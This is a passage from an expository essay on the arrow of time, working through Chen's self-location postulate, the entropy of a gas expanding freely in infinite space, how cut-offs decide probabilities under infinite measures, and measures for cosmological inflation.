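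Chen applies indifference to the history of a universe that satisfies the Past Hypothesis. If we give equal credence to equal stretches of time, we should expect to find ourselves in equilibrium, because the universe spends almost all of its history there. If time is endless, we cannot define such a distribution, because the total would be infinite. If we divide our credence equally among only the brains that have our present experiences, almost all of it goes to Boltzmann brains.

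Chen then assumes that we are not Boltzmann brains and that the Earth, the solar system and the Milky Way exist now as we see them. We divide our credence equally among all observers in any occurrence of the present macrostate. Almost all of these occurrences lie near the bottom of a dip in entropy, as in Boltzmann's universe, so even this assumption does not restore an ordinary past. We therefore reach the same conclusion as naive evidential reasoning, even though the Past Hypothesis is true in this universe.

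To prevent this, Chen adopts a version of the Near Past Hypothesis which says that we are in the first epoch and are equally likely to be any ordinary observer there with our current experiences. Winsberg's version only places us in that epoch, whereas Chen's also covers the possibility that it contains several copies of us. Chen would like to derive his version from more evident principles of rationality but does not see how, so he adds it to the theory as a fundamental postulate. He concludes that the Past Hypothesis needs an additional postulate about self-locating probabilities to explain the arrow of time, and calls this the Self-Location Thesis.

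The thesis depends on his assumptions. If the universe collapses in the next hundred billion years, practically every observer lives in the first epoch, and indifference alone is enough to conclude that we are early. A new postulate is also unnecessary if the number of copies has no bearing on what one should believe, as the physicist Markus Müller maintains in McQueen and Müller (2026), *Realism about the external world*, a debate with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen. In Müller's theory, what you are likely to experience next depends only on your present state. In its simplest version, this state is a string of bits, and a continuation is more likely if a shorter computer program could produce the whole string. Someone with orderly memories should therefore expect an orderly future, however many copies of them are about to dissolve into equilibrium. The theory is radical, since Müller denies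 that an external world exists at the fundamental level, and McQueen rejects both the theory and its treatment of Boltzmann brains. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) similarly concludes, without arguing for that view of reality, that an observer who starts with a strong enough preference for simple explanations will make ordinary inferences even in a universe known to be full of Boltzmann brains.

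According to Chen, those who do accept indifference face a dilemma. If physics cannot include postulates about where we are, the Past Hypothesis cannot explain the arrow of time on its own. If physics can include them, a supporter of the eternal fluctuating universe may add one too, placing us in an entropy dip just deep enough to produce everything we now observe.

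## A gas expanding freely in infinite space

Both universes described so far have a maximum entropy and spend almost all of an endless future near it, where chance copies of our evidence outnumber ordinary ones. If entropy has no maximum, that stage never begins. In *Spontaneous Inflation and the Origin of the Arrow of Time* (2004), Carroll and Chen suggested that the entropy of the universe can increase without limit from any state. (This is the physicist Jennifer Chen, not the Chen of the Self-Location Thesis.) An arrow of time would then need no special beginning. Carroll and Chen compare entropy to the position of a particle on a slope that falls away forever. The particle comes in from far away, climbs until it stops for an instant, then turns round and leaves forever.

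Carroll and Chen applied the idea to a universe in which empty space keeps producing new inflating regions, for which nobody yet has an exact definition of entropy. Carroll later found that a far simpler system, a gas with no box around it, behaves in a similar way. He presented it in talks and developed it with the cosmologist Alan Guth and with Chien-Yao Tseng. Paula Reichert analysed it in a 2012 master's thesis, and Goldstein and colleagues built their 2016 paper around it. The central idea, as Guth puts it in *Infinite Phase Space and the Two-Headed Arrow of Time* (2013), is that if the maximum entropy is infinite, "any entropy is a low entropy".

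### One minimum in every history

The gas has N particles, each of mass 1, which never interact, so each one moves in a straight line at constant speed forever. We measure positions from the centre of mass, which we can take to be at rest. The size of the gas, y, is the average squared distance of the particles from the centre of mass, so √y is a kind of average distance.

If a particle has position q at time 0 and velocity v, its position at time t is q + vt, and its squared distance from the centre is q² + 2qvt + v²t². In three dimensions we add up one such expression for each coordinate. Averaging over all the particles gives

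y(t) = A + 2Bt + Ct²,

where A is the average of q², B is the average of qv and C is the average of v². Completing the square turns this into

y(t) = C(t + B/C)² + (A − B²/C).

The graph is a parabola that opens upwards, since C is positive unless every particle is at rest. It has one lowest point, at time −B/C, which Goldstein and colleagues call the central time. The last bracket is the size of the gas at that moment, and it cannot be negative because y is an average of squares.

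We can simplify this by writing x for the time since the central time, b for the smallest size, and choosing the unit of time so that C = 1. Then

y = x² + b.

A gas with b = 1 has size 2 at x = 1, size 10 at x = 3 and size 101 at x = 10. It has the same sizes at x = −1, −3 and −10.

Long before the central time, most of the particles are moving inwards. They pass through the central region and out the other side. Long after the central time, a particle's starting position matters little compared with how far it has travelled, so the fastest particles are the farthest out, and any two separate at a rate roughly proportional to the distance between them. Barbour (2016), in *Arrows of Time in Unconfined Systems*, calls this a Hubble-type expansion, after the way galaxies recede from one another, and points out that the gas approaches it in both directions of time.

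The gas never returns to an earlier state either. The quantity y changes at the rate 2x, which increases steadily and so never takes the same value twice. Poincaré's theorem does not apply, because this phase space has infinite volume.

Guth instead makes up a probability distribution for the particles' positions and velocities and picks the initial state from it at random. Any proper distribution has to put nearly all the particles, say 99.99 percent, inside some finite sphere. At first some particles move in and others move out, and there is no clear arrow of time. But their velocities never change, so eventually they all leave the sphere and the gas spreads out forever. The same happens if we follow the particles backwards in time.

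In the popular essay *The Universe Began In A State Of Extraodinarily Low Entropy*, Guth (2014) adds that the arrow of time would point the opposite way for observers in the deep past, but their experience would be no different from ours. He concludes that we no longer have any reason to suppose that the universe began with extraordinarily low entropy, though he describes the work as speculative.

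### Entropy without a ceiling

Goldstein and colleagues define an entropy for this gas using its size y as the only macro-variable. Microstates belong to the same macrostate if they have the same energy and their sizes fall in the same very narrow interval. We then need the phase-space volume of each macrostate.

The positions of N particles have 3N coordinates, and fixing the centre of mass leaves 3N − 3. We can treat these as the coordinates of a single point in a space with 3N − 3 dimensions. The squared distance of this point from the origin is the sum of the squares of all the coordinates, which is Ny.

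The area of a disc grows as the square of its radius, the volume of a ball as the cube, and the volume of a ball in d dimensions as the radius to the power d. All the arrangements with a size of at most y therefore fill a ball whose volume is proportional to y to the power (3N − 3)/2. The macrostate is only the thin outermost shell of this ball, so its volume is proportional to the rate at which the ball's volume grows as y increases. This lowers the power by one, just as the rate of growth of y³ is 3y², so the shell's volume is proportional to y to the power (3N − 5)/2.

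The velocities also contribute to the phase-space volume. Their possible values depend on the total energy and not on the size of the gas, so they multiply every macrostate's volume by the same number. Taking the logarithm gives

S = ((3N − 5)/2) k log y + constant.

The result is close to that for an ordinary gas, whose entropy depends on the volume V of its container as Nk log V. A region of average width √y has a volume proportional to y to the power 3/2, so the entropy depends on y as (3N/2) k log y.

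The entropy increases whenever y does, so it also has one minimum, at the central time, and rises from there in both directions. In the example with b = 1, the entropy per particle exceeds its minimum by about 1.0k at x = 1, 3.5k at x = 3 and 6.9k at x = 10. The rise slows but never stops. Late in the expansion, each doubling of the time since the minimum adds about 2.1k per particle.

A gas in a box reaches equilibrium because one macrostate takes up nearly all the available volume. A gas expanding freely in infinite space has no such macrostate. Whatever the size of the gas, the macrostate with twice its y has about 2^(3N/2) times the volume. The total volume is infinite, and any finite range of sizes makes up a zero fraction of it. Barbour quotes the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs, who noted in 1902 that a finite mass of gas in infinite space has no thermodynamic equilibrium.

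An infinite phase-space volume does not guarantee an arrow of time. Lazarovici and Reichert warn that the low-entropy macrostates could together be as large as the high-entropy ones, or larger. The high-entropy macrostates could also be so far away that the system would take too long to reach them. Neither problem arises for the free gas, because the parabola follows from the particles' motion and holds for every history in which they move at all.

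### Two facts that seem to conflict

Goldstein and colleagues state the puzzle as a conflict between two facts. Fact 1 is that entropy rises in both directions from a central time, apart from small fluctuations. Fact 2 is the standard result described earlier, that most microstates below maximum entropy evolve to higher entropy in both directions of time. In the free gas, Fact 1 holds for every history, without fluctuations, and Fact 2 should apply to every macrostate because there is no maximum entropy.

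Suppose such a universe is billions of years past its central time. By Fact 1, its entropy has been rising all that time. By Fact 2, most microstates that fit its present macrostate have their lowest entropy about now.

Fact 1 is about a single microstate followed through its whole history, while Fact 2 is about all the microstates that share a macrostate, most of which have quite different histories from the real one. To compare the two facts, we need to know how the microstates of a given size are distributed over the time since the central time.

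### Where most microstates of a given size lie

We can again treat the gas as a single point in a space with 3N − 3 dimensions. Each coordinate changes at a constant rate, so the point moves in a straight line. The line has one point closest to the origin, which the gas reaches at the central time. With the units chosen above, the gas has moved a distance x√N along the line since then, and its closest distance to the origin was √(Nb). By Pythagoras's theorem, its squared distance from the origin is now Nx² + Nb. Dividing by N gives y = x² + b again.

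As time passes, x increases and b = y − x² stays the same. The laws preserve phase-space volume, so the density of that volume over x and y can depend only on b.

To find out how it depends on b, we can repeat the argument about the ball and the shell. The distance √(Nb) lies in the directions at right angles to the line of motion, and there are 3N − 4 of these, one fewer than before. The volume with at most a given b grows as b to the power (3N − 4)/2, and the shell has one power less, which is (3N − 6)/2 or 3(N − 2)/2. The density is therefore

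ρ(x, y) ∝ (y − x²)^(3(N−2)/2),

for all x and y with y at least as large as x². Goldstein and colleagues obtain the same formula by a longer calculation with spherical coordinates.

For most of their argument, they replace it with a simpler density,

ρ(x, y) ∝ exp(y − x²).

This also increases with b and depends only on y − x², so it is constant along every history. At any fixed size y, it is a bell curve in x, proportional to exp(−x²), with more than 99 percent of it between x = −2 and x = 2. When N is large, the exact density is also a bell curve in x at fixed y, but its width grows in proportion to √y.

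The width of the exact curve follows from a simple symmetry. On the surface of an ordinary globe, the average squared height above or below the plane of the equator is a third of the squared radius, because the three directions share the squared radius equally. For the gas, 3N − 3 directions share the total Ny equally, and one of them is the direction of motion. The average of Nx² is therefore Ny/(3N − 3), and a typical value of x is

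√(y/(3N)).

In a space with a huge number of dimensions, practically the whole surface of a sphere lies very close to any given equator.

We can also see this from the particles' motion. In the chosen units, x is the average of each particle's position times its velocity, which is the quantity B from the first formula for y, at the present moment. Particles moving away from the centre add to this average, and particles moving towards it subtract from it. In nearly all arrangements of a given size, about as many particles move in as out, so their contributions almost cancel. After a long expansion, almost every particle is moving outwards. The same cancellation puts Guth's random starting states near their central times, if he draws positions and velocities independently.

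### What naive evidential reasoning concludes

An observer who knows only the gas's size and energy could apply naive evidential reasoning to it. Goldstein and colleagues do not quantify this observer's conclusions, but we can calculate them from the exact density.

The entropy has risen since the central time by

((3N − 5)/2) k log(y/(y − x²)),

or will fall by that amount if the central time is still to come. In nearly all the microstates x² is a tiny fraction of y, so the logarithm is almost exactly x²/y. The average of x²/y is 1/(3N − 3). Multiplying the two gives

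k × (3N − 5)/(2(3N − 3)) ≈ k/2.

The observer therefore expects the entropy to be only about k/2 above its minimum, where k is Boltzmann's constant, no matter how many particles there are or how large the gas has become. The difference exceeds 5k in only about one microstate in 600.

To convert x into years, we use the gas's expansion age as the unit of time. This is √y divided by the average speed √C, which is the time the gas would take to reach its present size from a single point. In a gas that has expanded greatly, the expansion age is close to the actual time since the central time. The typical time from the minimum is the expansion age divided by √(3N). For N = 10²⁴, roughly the number of molecules in 30 grams of water, √(3N) is about 1.7 × 10¹². If the expansion age is 13.8 billion years, the observer concludes that the gas was at its smallest about three days ago or will be about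 three days from now.

Suppose y is in fact now 100 times its minimum, so the gas is ten times as wide as it was at the central time. Then x² is 99 percent of y, and the central time was 13.7 billion years ago. Since then the entropy has risen by (3N/2) k log 100, or about 6.9Nk. The observer's estimate of the date gets worse as the number of particles increases.

| Number of particles | Typical time from the minimum, by naive evidential reasoning | Actual rise in entropy if y is 100 times its minimum |
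|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 million years | 680k |
| 3 × 10¹⁹ (a cubic centimetre of air) | a year and a half | 2 × 10²⁰ k |
| 10²⁴ | three days | 7 × 10²⁴ k |
| 10⁸⁰ (about the number of atoms in the observable universe) | 2.5 × 10⁻²³ seconds | 7 × 10⁸⁰ k |

The observer would also be extremely confident. In a fraction of about 10^(−3N) of the microstates with the present size, where N is the number of particles, the gas has been or will be 100 times smaller in y.

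The observer would infer that 13.8 billion years ago the gas was 1.4 times as wide as it is now and shrinking. In fact, it was about a tenth of its present width and had almost stopped contracting. The same reasoning would have been right for a gas that really was near its central time. How often this reasoning succeeds therefore depends on whether we average over sizes or over histories, and these averages can disagree when the total volume is infinite.

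### How much depends on using only the size

An observer who could see the particles' velocities could calculate x directly, since x is the average of position times velocity, and would correctly place the minimum 13.7 billion years ago. The three-day estimate comes from an observer with very little evidence. In the real universe, astronomers can see that distant galaxies are moving away from us.

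An observer who knows only the gas's size also makes poor predictions, although naive evidential reasoning is supposed to work well for the future. The observer predicts that the gas will be 1.4 times as wide in another 13.8 billion years, but it will be twice as wide. The observer correctly predicts that entropy will rise, but underestimates the rise by half. An ordinary gas in a box soon loses any large-scale trace of its earlier motion, but this gas never does, because nothing changes its particles' velocities.

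Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that using y alone is an over-simplification. They note that entropy never changes in this model if we use the macro-variables of kinetic theory, which explains the behaviour of gases by the motion of their particles. Kinetic theory divides the possible positions and velocities of a single particle into cells and records how many particles are in each.

We can see why the entropy stays constant by plotting each particle of a one-dimensional gas as a dot on a graph, with position on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical axis. The dots at the top move right faster than those below them, so the cloud shears into a long, thin streak. Shearing changes the cloud's shape but not its area, so the density of dots around any particle stays the same. The kinetic-theory entropy depends only on this density.

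This is strictly true only for extremely small cells. Chakraborti, Dhar and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy growth during free expansion of an ideal gas*, simulated ten million particles that pass through one another in a one-dimensional box, starting in the left half. With cells of a fixed size, entropy rose almost to its maximum, with small oscillations, but halving the width of the velocity cells doubled the time this took. When they instead defined the macrostate by only the mass, momentum and energy in each small part of the box, entropy rose steadily. In infinite space, the streak should also eventually become thinner than any given cell, so entropy would stay level for a while and then start to rise. But when the rise began would depend on the width of the cells, which people choose.

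When the gas is in a box, collisions between particles remove this dependence. In *Boltzmann's entropy during free expansion of an interacting ideal gas*, Chakraborti, Dhar and Kundu (2022) repeated the experiment with interacting particles. As they increased the number of particles and shrank the cells, the entropy curves for both kinds of macrostate converged on the same steadily rising curve.

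In infinite space, however, the particles eventually move too far apart to collide. Bardos, Gamba and colleagues (2014), in *Global Solutions of the Boltzmann Equation over R^D near Global Maxwellians*, proved that a sufficiently thin gas ends up moving like free particles if it starts close to a special kind of expanding state in which collisions have no overall effect. The gas's kinetic-theory entropy never decreases, but it generally stops short of the highest value that the conserved quantities allow, which is finite. The unlimited entropy growth on which Carroll's argument depends comes from counting the size of the gas and ignoring how its particles' velocities line up with their positions.

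Barbour's more basic objection is that thermodynamics defines entropy for systems in equilibrium, with a definite volume and temperature, and a gas in infinite space has neither. He also thinks that the free gas is at its most disordered near the central time and becomes more orderly as it expands, because the particles sort themselves by speed. He accepts that the model has two opposite arrows of time but finds it "very questionable" to say that entropy increases along them.

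Entropy can also depend on the logarithm of size when particles interact. In *Classical fractons with cosmological fixed points*, Singh, Jatkar and colleagues (2026) studied particles that cannot move in isolation, only when others are present. In a simulated history with 1,000 such particles, the overall size R also grew in both directions of time from a minimum. For large R and fixed conserved quantities, they calculate an entropy of ((9N − 20)/2) k log R plus a constant. For the free gas, where R is proportional to √y, the corresponding term is (3N − 5) k log R. The entropy of the interacting particles therefore rises about one and a half times as fast with the logarithm of size, and it also has no maximum.

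## How the cut-off decides the answer for the expanding gas

An observer who knows only the size of the expanding gas concludes that its entropy is lowest about now. How often this conclusion is right depends on what share of all the gas's possible states, at every size and every date, lie close to their central time. Goldstein and colleagues show that this share has no single value.

### One strip, two answers

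We can plot each state of the gas as a point, with x, the time since the gas's central time, on the horizontal axis and its size y on the vertical axis. Each history is a parabola, y = x² + b, where b is the gas's smallest size. We again use the simplified density exp(y − x²). If we count a state as near the minimum when x is between −2 and 2, these states fill a vertical strip four units wide.

Take all the states of one size. They form a horizontal line, and the density along it is proportional to exp(−x²), whatever the size, so the strip contains 99.5 percent of these states. (Goldstein and colleagues say only that the share is above 0.9, which is enough for their argument.)

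The density is e^b everywhere on the parabola of a single history, so equal stretches of time have equal weight. If we follow the history from x = −100 to x = 100, the strip contains 4 units of time out of 200, or 2 percent. If we follow it from −1,000 to 1,000, the strip contains 0.2 percent. The complete history lasts forever, so the strip's share of it is zero.

Every state has exactly one size and belongs to exactly one history, so we can group the states by size or by history. If 99.5 percent of the states of each size are in the strip, it seems that 99.5 percent of all states must be in it. But if practically none of the states in each history are in the strip, it seems that practically none of the states overall can be in it.

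### Two integers picked at random

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti discussed a simpler version of this conflict, which he credited to Paul Lévy. Someone picks two positive integers, i and j, so that no integer is more likely than any other. How likely is it that i is smaller than j?

Suppose we learn that i is 17. Only 17 values of j are 17 or less, and infinitely many are greater, so we should be certain that i is smaller than j. The same goes for any other value of i. If we instead learn that j is 17, only 16 values of i are smaller, so we should be certain that i is not smaller than j. Before we learn either number, we know that learning i would make us certain that i is smaller, and learning j would make us certain that it is not.

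Standard probability theory avoids the conflict by not allowing anyone to pick an integer in this way. Its rule of countable additivity says that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities, so the probabilities of all the integers must add up to one. If every integer has the same positive probability, they add up to infinity, and if every integer has probability zero, they add up to zero. According to *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a set of University of Pittsburgh course notes, a common solution is to follow de Finetti and drop the rule. Probabilities then have to add up only for finite lists, so each integer can have probability zero even though some integer is certain to come up.

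Dropping the rule also puts at risk a property that de Finetti noticed and called conglomerability. A probability is conglomerable for a given division into cases if the overall value always stays within the range of the values for the separate cases. For example, if the chance of rain is between 20 and 40 percent on each day of the week, the chance of rain on a day picked at random should be too. *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1984) uses the two integers as its example. Conglomerability requires the probability that i is smaller to be 1 if we divide the possibilities by the value of i, and 0 if we divide them by the value of j, so it must fail for at least one of the two divisions.

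They also prove how large the failure can be. Any probability that obeys only the finite rule is a mixture of an ordinary, countably additive probability and one with no countably additive part. The gap between the overall probability and the probabilities in the separate cases can be no larger than the weight of the second component. When the probability covers a rich enough collection of events, some division into cases brings the gap as close to that limit as one likes. An ordinary probability has no second component, so it never fails in this way, whether the list of cases is finite or infinite.

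Pruss (2015), in a blog post on countably infinite fair lotteries, describes relying on such a probability repeatedly. After each draw, you are nearly certain that the next number will be larger. You can see that many of these judgements will be wrong, but you remain just as certain about the next draw. Someone who lives through the expansion of the gas and knows only its size is in much the same position. At each of a thousand widely spaced dates, this observer is 99.5 percent sure that the central time is within two units of the present, and is wrong on all but one or two of those dates.

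The American physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that this sort of paradox was simply a mistake. In *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), a draft chapter of his textbook, he lets i run from 1 to M and j from 1 to N, so that the possible pairs form a finite rectangle, and only afterwards lets the rectangle grow. Counting the pairs shows that, in a large rectangle, the probability that i is smaller is close to

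1 − M/(2N) if M is at most N, and N/(2M) if M is at least N.

The probability is about one half when M and N are equal, 95 percent when N is ten times M, and 5 percent when M is ten times N. It depends entirely on the ratio of M to N, which we discard when we say only that both numbers are infinite. Jaynes concludes that conglomerability never fails if one does the arithmetic on finite sets first and takes the limit last.

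Schervish and colleagues, by contrast, treat the failure as a real feature of probabilities that obey only the finite rule. We don't need to settle this to deal with the gas, because on either view "two integers picked at random" doesn't determine the answer until someone specifies the shape of the rectangle.

### Averages need a finite total

In the gas, size corresponds to one integer and history to the other. If the total weight of all the states were finite, we could find the strip's share by averaging its share at each size, giving more weight to sizes with more states, or by averaging over histories instead. Goldstein and colleagues point out that for an ordinary probability the two averages must agree, since both add up the same finite total.

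The gas has no such total. The states of size y together have a weight proportional to e^y, which grows without limit as y increases. Each thin bundle of neighbouring histories has a weight proportional to e^b times the duration of those histories, which is infinite. We cannot calculate an average from either set of weights, because neither has a finite sum to divide by. The strip and the rest of the graph both have infinite weight.

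Schiffrin and Wald (2012), in *Measure and Probability in Cosmology*, distinguish three cases when the total measure is infinite. A property has probability 0 if it holds only in a finite volume, and probability 1 if it fails only in a finite volume. If it holds in an infinite volume and fails in an infinite volume, the measure gives no answer. We then have to add a cut-off rule, which specifies a sequence of growing finite regions that together cover everything. The fraction of each region's volume where the property holds may approach a limit, but we can choose the sequence to give any limit we like, or none.

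Schiffrin and Wald illustrate this with the even numbers. If we count through the positive integers in the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half of them are even. If we count them in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, a third are even. Both lists contain every positive integer exactly once. They grant that someone could call the usual order more natural, but that judgement isn't part of the counting measure itself.

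### Two cut-offs for the gas

Goldstein and colleagues consider two finite regions for the gas. One contains every state whose size is between a lower and an upper limit, whatever its date, so on the graph it is the area between two horizontal lines. The strip covers 99.5 percent of every horizontal line, and therefore 99.5 percent of the region, wherever the limits are set.

The other region contains a band of histories, those with a smallest size b between two limits, and follows each of them from x = −L to x = L. On the graph, two parabolas and two vertical lines enclose it. The strip has 4 units of time out of 2L in every history, so its share of the region is

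4/(2L) = 2/L.

This is 20 percent for L = 10, 0.2 percent for L = 1,000 and 0.0002 percent for L = 1,000,000.

Both regions have a finite weight, so the two ways of averaging agree within each. In the band of histories with b between 0 and 1 and L = 1,000, for example, the average over sizes must also be 0.2 percent. This is possible even though the strip has 99.5 percent of the states of every size, because the band contains only a few of the states of each size. At most sizes in the band, none of those few are in the strip. At size 500,000, for instance, the band contains only states with x very close to 707 or −707, which are outside the strip.

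### Why a ceiling on size favours the minimum

A limit on size shortens histories in a similar way. Suppose we count only states with a size of at most 10,000. A gas whose smallest size is 1 stays within the limit from about x = −100 to x = 100, and the strip covers 2 percent of that time. A gas whose smallest size is 9,999 stays within the limit only from x = −1 to x = 1, which is entirely within the strip. The density at any moment is e^b, so each unit of time in the second history has e⁹⁹⁹⁸ times as much weight as a unit of time in the first. That number has more than 4,300 digits, so it hardly matters that the first history spends a hundred times as long within the limit.

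In general, a history with its minimum a distance u below the ceiling stays under it for 2√u units of time, and each of those units has a weight proportional to exp(−u). The total weight of such histories is therefore proportional to

√u × exp(−u).

The average depth u of a history's minimum below the ceiling is 1.5. Histories with a minimum less than 4 below the ceiling carry about 95 percent of the weight, and they stay in the strip for the whole time that we count them. At the average depth, we count about 2.4 units of time from a history that lasts forever.

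A ceiling on size thus keeps only the bottom tip of most of the parabolas that matter. Naive evidential reasoning has a success rate of 99.5 percent in this region largely because the region excludes nearly all the dates at which the reasoning would fail.

Raising the ceiling does not help. Each history stays in the count for longer, so the strip's share of it falls towards zero, but new histories keep entering at the top and outweigh all the earlier ones. Each time the ceiling rises by one unit, the added layer contains 63 percent of the new total.

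| Ceiling on size | Strip's share of the history with b = 0 | Strip's share of all states under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 99.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 99.5% |

The effect does not depend on the simplified density, which only makes the arithmetic easier. Under the exact density, the bell curve gets wider as the gas grows, so a strip of fixed width no longer works. We can instead call a state near the minimum if its entropy is within 5k of the lowest value in its history. At every size, all but about one state in 600 meets this condition, but in every history it holds for only a limited time. For a gas of 10²⁴ particles with an expansion age of 13.8 billion years at its central time, it holds only up to about nine days before or after that time.

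The ceiling has the same effect under the exact density. Most of the weight belongs to histories whose smallest size is within about one part in N of the ceiling, where N is the number of particles. If we set the ceiling at the size that corresponds to an expansion age of 13.8 billion years, a typical counted history of a gas of 10²⁴ particles stays under the ceiling for about ten days.

The conflict does not arise for an undisturbed gas in a box with ergodic motion, where counting states and counting moments in a history give the same result. Schiffrin and Wald think phase-space volume is a good guide to probability for ordinary systems because of this agreement, not because we are ignorant of the exact state. They give a gas without a container as an example of a system that can never explore its phase space this way.

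### Every value in between

We can also combine the two kinds of region. Suppose we count every state under some high ceiling, and also follow from x = −1,000 to x = 1,000 every history whose minimum is at least a distance d below the ceiling, including the parts above the ceiling. The strip's share then depends on d.

| Histories that we follow for the full time | Strip's share of the region |
|---|---|
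| none | 99.5% |
| minimum at least 10 below the ceiling | 95% |
| minimum at least 7 below the ceiling | 49% |
| minimum at least 5 below the ceiling | 12% |
| all with a minimum under the ceiling | 0.2% |

In units of e to the power of the ceiling, the states under the ceiling have a total weight of √π, or about 1.8. The histories that we follow for the full time have a weight of about 2,000 × exp(−d), which is also about 1.8 when d is 7. The region then has two parts of about equal weight. The strip covers nearly all of one part and hardly any of the other, so it has about half of the total weight.

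By choosing d, we can give the strip any share between 0.2 and 99.5 percent, and by following the histories for longer, we can bring its share as close to zero as we like. We can also make the share settle at any value we choose while the region grows to cover every possible state of the gas. To do this, we keep raising the ceiling and following the histories for longer, and increase d just enough to keep the two weights in the same proportion.

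Every cut-off that eventually covers everything gives the same two limits. Among the states of any one size, the strip's share tends to 99.5 percent, because those states have a finite total weight. Within any one history, the strip's share tends to zero, because we count more and more of the history and only four units of it are in the strip. The cut-off affects only how we combine sizes or histories into a single figure. The choice of which cut-off to trust, if any, depends on what we want the figure for, and the measure does not determine that choice.

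### How likely was inflation?

Cosmologists have run into the same problem with a measure for whole universes. According to the theory of inflation, the very early universe briefly expanded extremely fast. Cosmologists count this growth in e-folds, each of which multiplies every distance by e, or about 2.7. Realistic models need 50 to 60 e-folds, and 60 multiply distances by about 10²⁶. Inflation is supposed to explain why the universe is so smooth and so close to spatially flat, but it would be a weaker explanation if inflation were extremely unlikely.

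In 1987, Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart derived a measure on possible universes from the equations of general relativity, just as the Liouville measure follows from the laws of motion of particles. In the simplest model, the universe is perfectly uniform and flat and contains a single field, φ, which can drive inflation. The expansion rate never increases in this model, so it can serve as a clock. At any given expansion rate, two numbers specify the universe: the value of φ, which has a limited range, and the scale factor a, which measures how far space has expanded and has no upper limit. Under the measure, the volume of universes with a scale factor up to a is proportional to a³, so the volume of all the universes is infinite.

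The obvious remedy is to put a ceiling on the scale factor. The result then depends on when the ceiling applies, even though the ceiling's height cancels out and how much a flat universe inflates depends only on φ.

*Unitary Evolution and Cosmological Fine-Tuning* (Carroll and Tam, 2010) considers only flat universes and applies the measure at a very early time, when the expansion rate was close to the highest at which physicists expect general relativity to hold. At that time, the field φ can lie up to about 470,000 units either side of zero. A universe with a rising field gets 60 e-folds or fewer only if φ starts between −24 and 6. The probability of more than 60 e-folds is therefore 0.99996.

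Gibbons and Turok had found the opposite in *The Measure Problem in Cosmology* (2008). They treat universes as identical if they are so nearly flat that no observation could tell them apart. *Comments on the Canonical Measure in Cosmology* (2012) explains that this amounts to a cut-off on the scale factor. Gibbons and Turok apply it near the end of inflation, and their probability for N e-folds falls roughly as exp(−3N). For 60 e-folds, Schiffrin and Wald put that probability at about 10⁻⁸⁰.

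The factor exp(−3N) follows from a late ceiling on the scale factor. Inflating by N e-folds makes a universe e^N times larger than it would otherwise have been, so to be under a late ceiling it must have started with a scale factor about e^N times smaller. The volume of possible starting points is proportional to the cube of the scale factor, so it shrinks by a factor of about e^(3N). Schiffrin and Wald describe the universes that inflate as "pushed out" to large values of a. An early ceiling includes them because it applies before this happens, while a late ceiling excludes nearly all of them. As in the gas, a limit on size at a late date favours histories that have grown little. Schiffrin and Wald credit Hawking and Don Page with explaining this in 1988, and add that the explanation does not seem to be widely known.

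*Measures in Multifield Inflation* (2016) describes the difference in terms of the field. By the time Gibbons and Turok apply their measure, the expansion has squeezed most histories into a very narrow range of field values. This range gets almost no weight if we assume that all field values are equally likely at that late date, but it gets most of the weight if we assume they are equally likely early on, because most histories then end up there.

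Gibbons and Turok argue that the scale factor of a flat universe has no physical meaning, and that for inflation their result hardly depends on exactly where they set the cut-off, provided they apply it late enough. Carroll and Tam object that this procedure throws away almost all the solutions and keeps only a set of measure zero. They add that it may be unfair to inflation, which tends to make universes flat. Schiffrin and Wald conclude that the measure alone cannot determine whether the cut-off belongs at the earliest moment, at a late time or nowhere at all.

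The real universe is not perfectly uniform, and Schiffrin and Wald calculated that including small ripples in density and in the shape of space moves the two results further apart. An early ceiling then makes inflation even more probable than in the uniform model. With a late ceiling, each ripple in density, together with two gravitational waves, multiplies the probability of N e-folds by a further e⁻⁷ᴺ. For 60 e-folds, one such set reduces the probability from about 10⁻⁸⁰ to about 10⁻²⁶⁰.

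Carroll and Tam do not trust their own figure of 0.99996, because it leaves out these irregularities. In a second calculation, they find that of the universes that were as smooth as ours when matter and radiation had equal energy densities, less than one in 10 to the power of 66 million was also smooth much earlier, as inflation requires. This calculation needs no ceiling on the scale factor, because it fixes the state at a later time, much as we fixed the size of the gas by looking along a horizontal line. Schiffrin and Wald object that it therefore has the same weakness as naive evidential reasoning, which gets the past wrong in a universe that obeys the second law. Carroll and Tam conclude that the measure cannot explain our universe's early smoothness, with or without inflation, and that physics needs a separate theory of initial conditions. They do not conclude that inflation never took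 place.

The infinity in the cosmological model, like the one in the gas, comes from counting the same kind of system at every possible size. Gibbons and Turok say it arises because enlarging a flat universe gives another solution that looks exactly the same from inside. Gryb (2025), in *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time*, argues more generally that the overall size of the universe has no observable consequences, although its rate of change does. Barbour, Koslowski and Mercati (2015), in *Entropy and the Typicality of Universes*, leave out size and count only the shapes a system of particles can take, which gives a finite measure.

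## Universes with gravity and without a maximum entropy

The particles of the free gas never affect one another, so they could not form a star, and a universe with gravity is a more realistic test. Lazarovici and Reichert argue that a universe of particles attracting one another by Newton's law behaves much like the free gas. Its entropy has no maximum and typically rises forever in both directions of time from a single low point. Carroll and Chen's universe, in which empty space produces new universes, would also have no maximum entropy, but it depends on physics that nobody yet understands well.

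### Why the usual entropy is infinite

The usual way to find the entropy of a gas is to add up the phase-space volume of every microstate in which N particles with total energy E lie inside a region of volume V. With gravity, this sum is infinite. Two particles of mass m a distance r apart have a potential energy of −Gm²/r, where G is Newton's constant. This falls without limit as they approach each other. The total energy is fixed, so their kinetic energy rises without limit, which allows more possible momenta.

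For N particles, the volume of possible momenta is proportional to the kinetic energy to the power (3N − 2)/2. When one pair is very close together, at separation r, the kinetic energy is roughly proportional to 1/r, and the volume of positions with a separation near r is proportional to r². With two particles in all, the momentum factor is 1/r², which cancels the r², so the total volume is finite. With three, the product is 1/r^1.5, which adds up to infinity as r approaches zero. Each additional particle makes the product grow faster as r shrinks.

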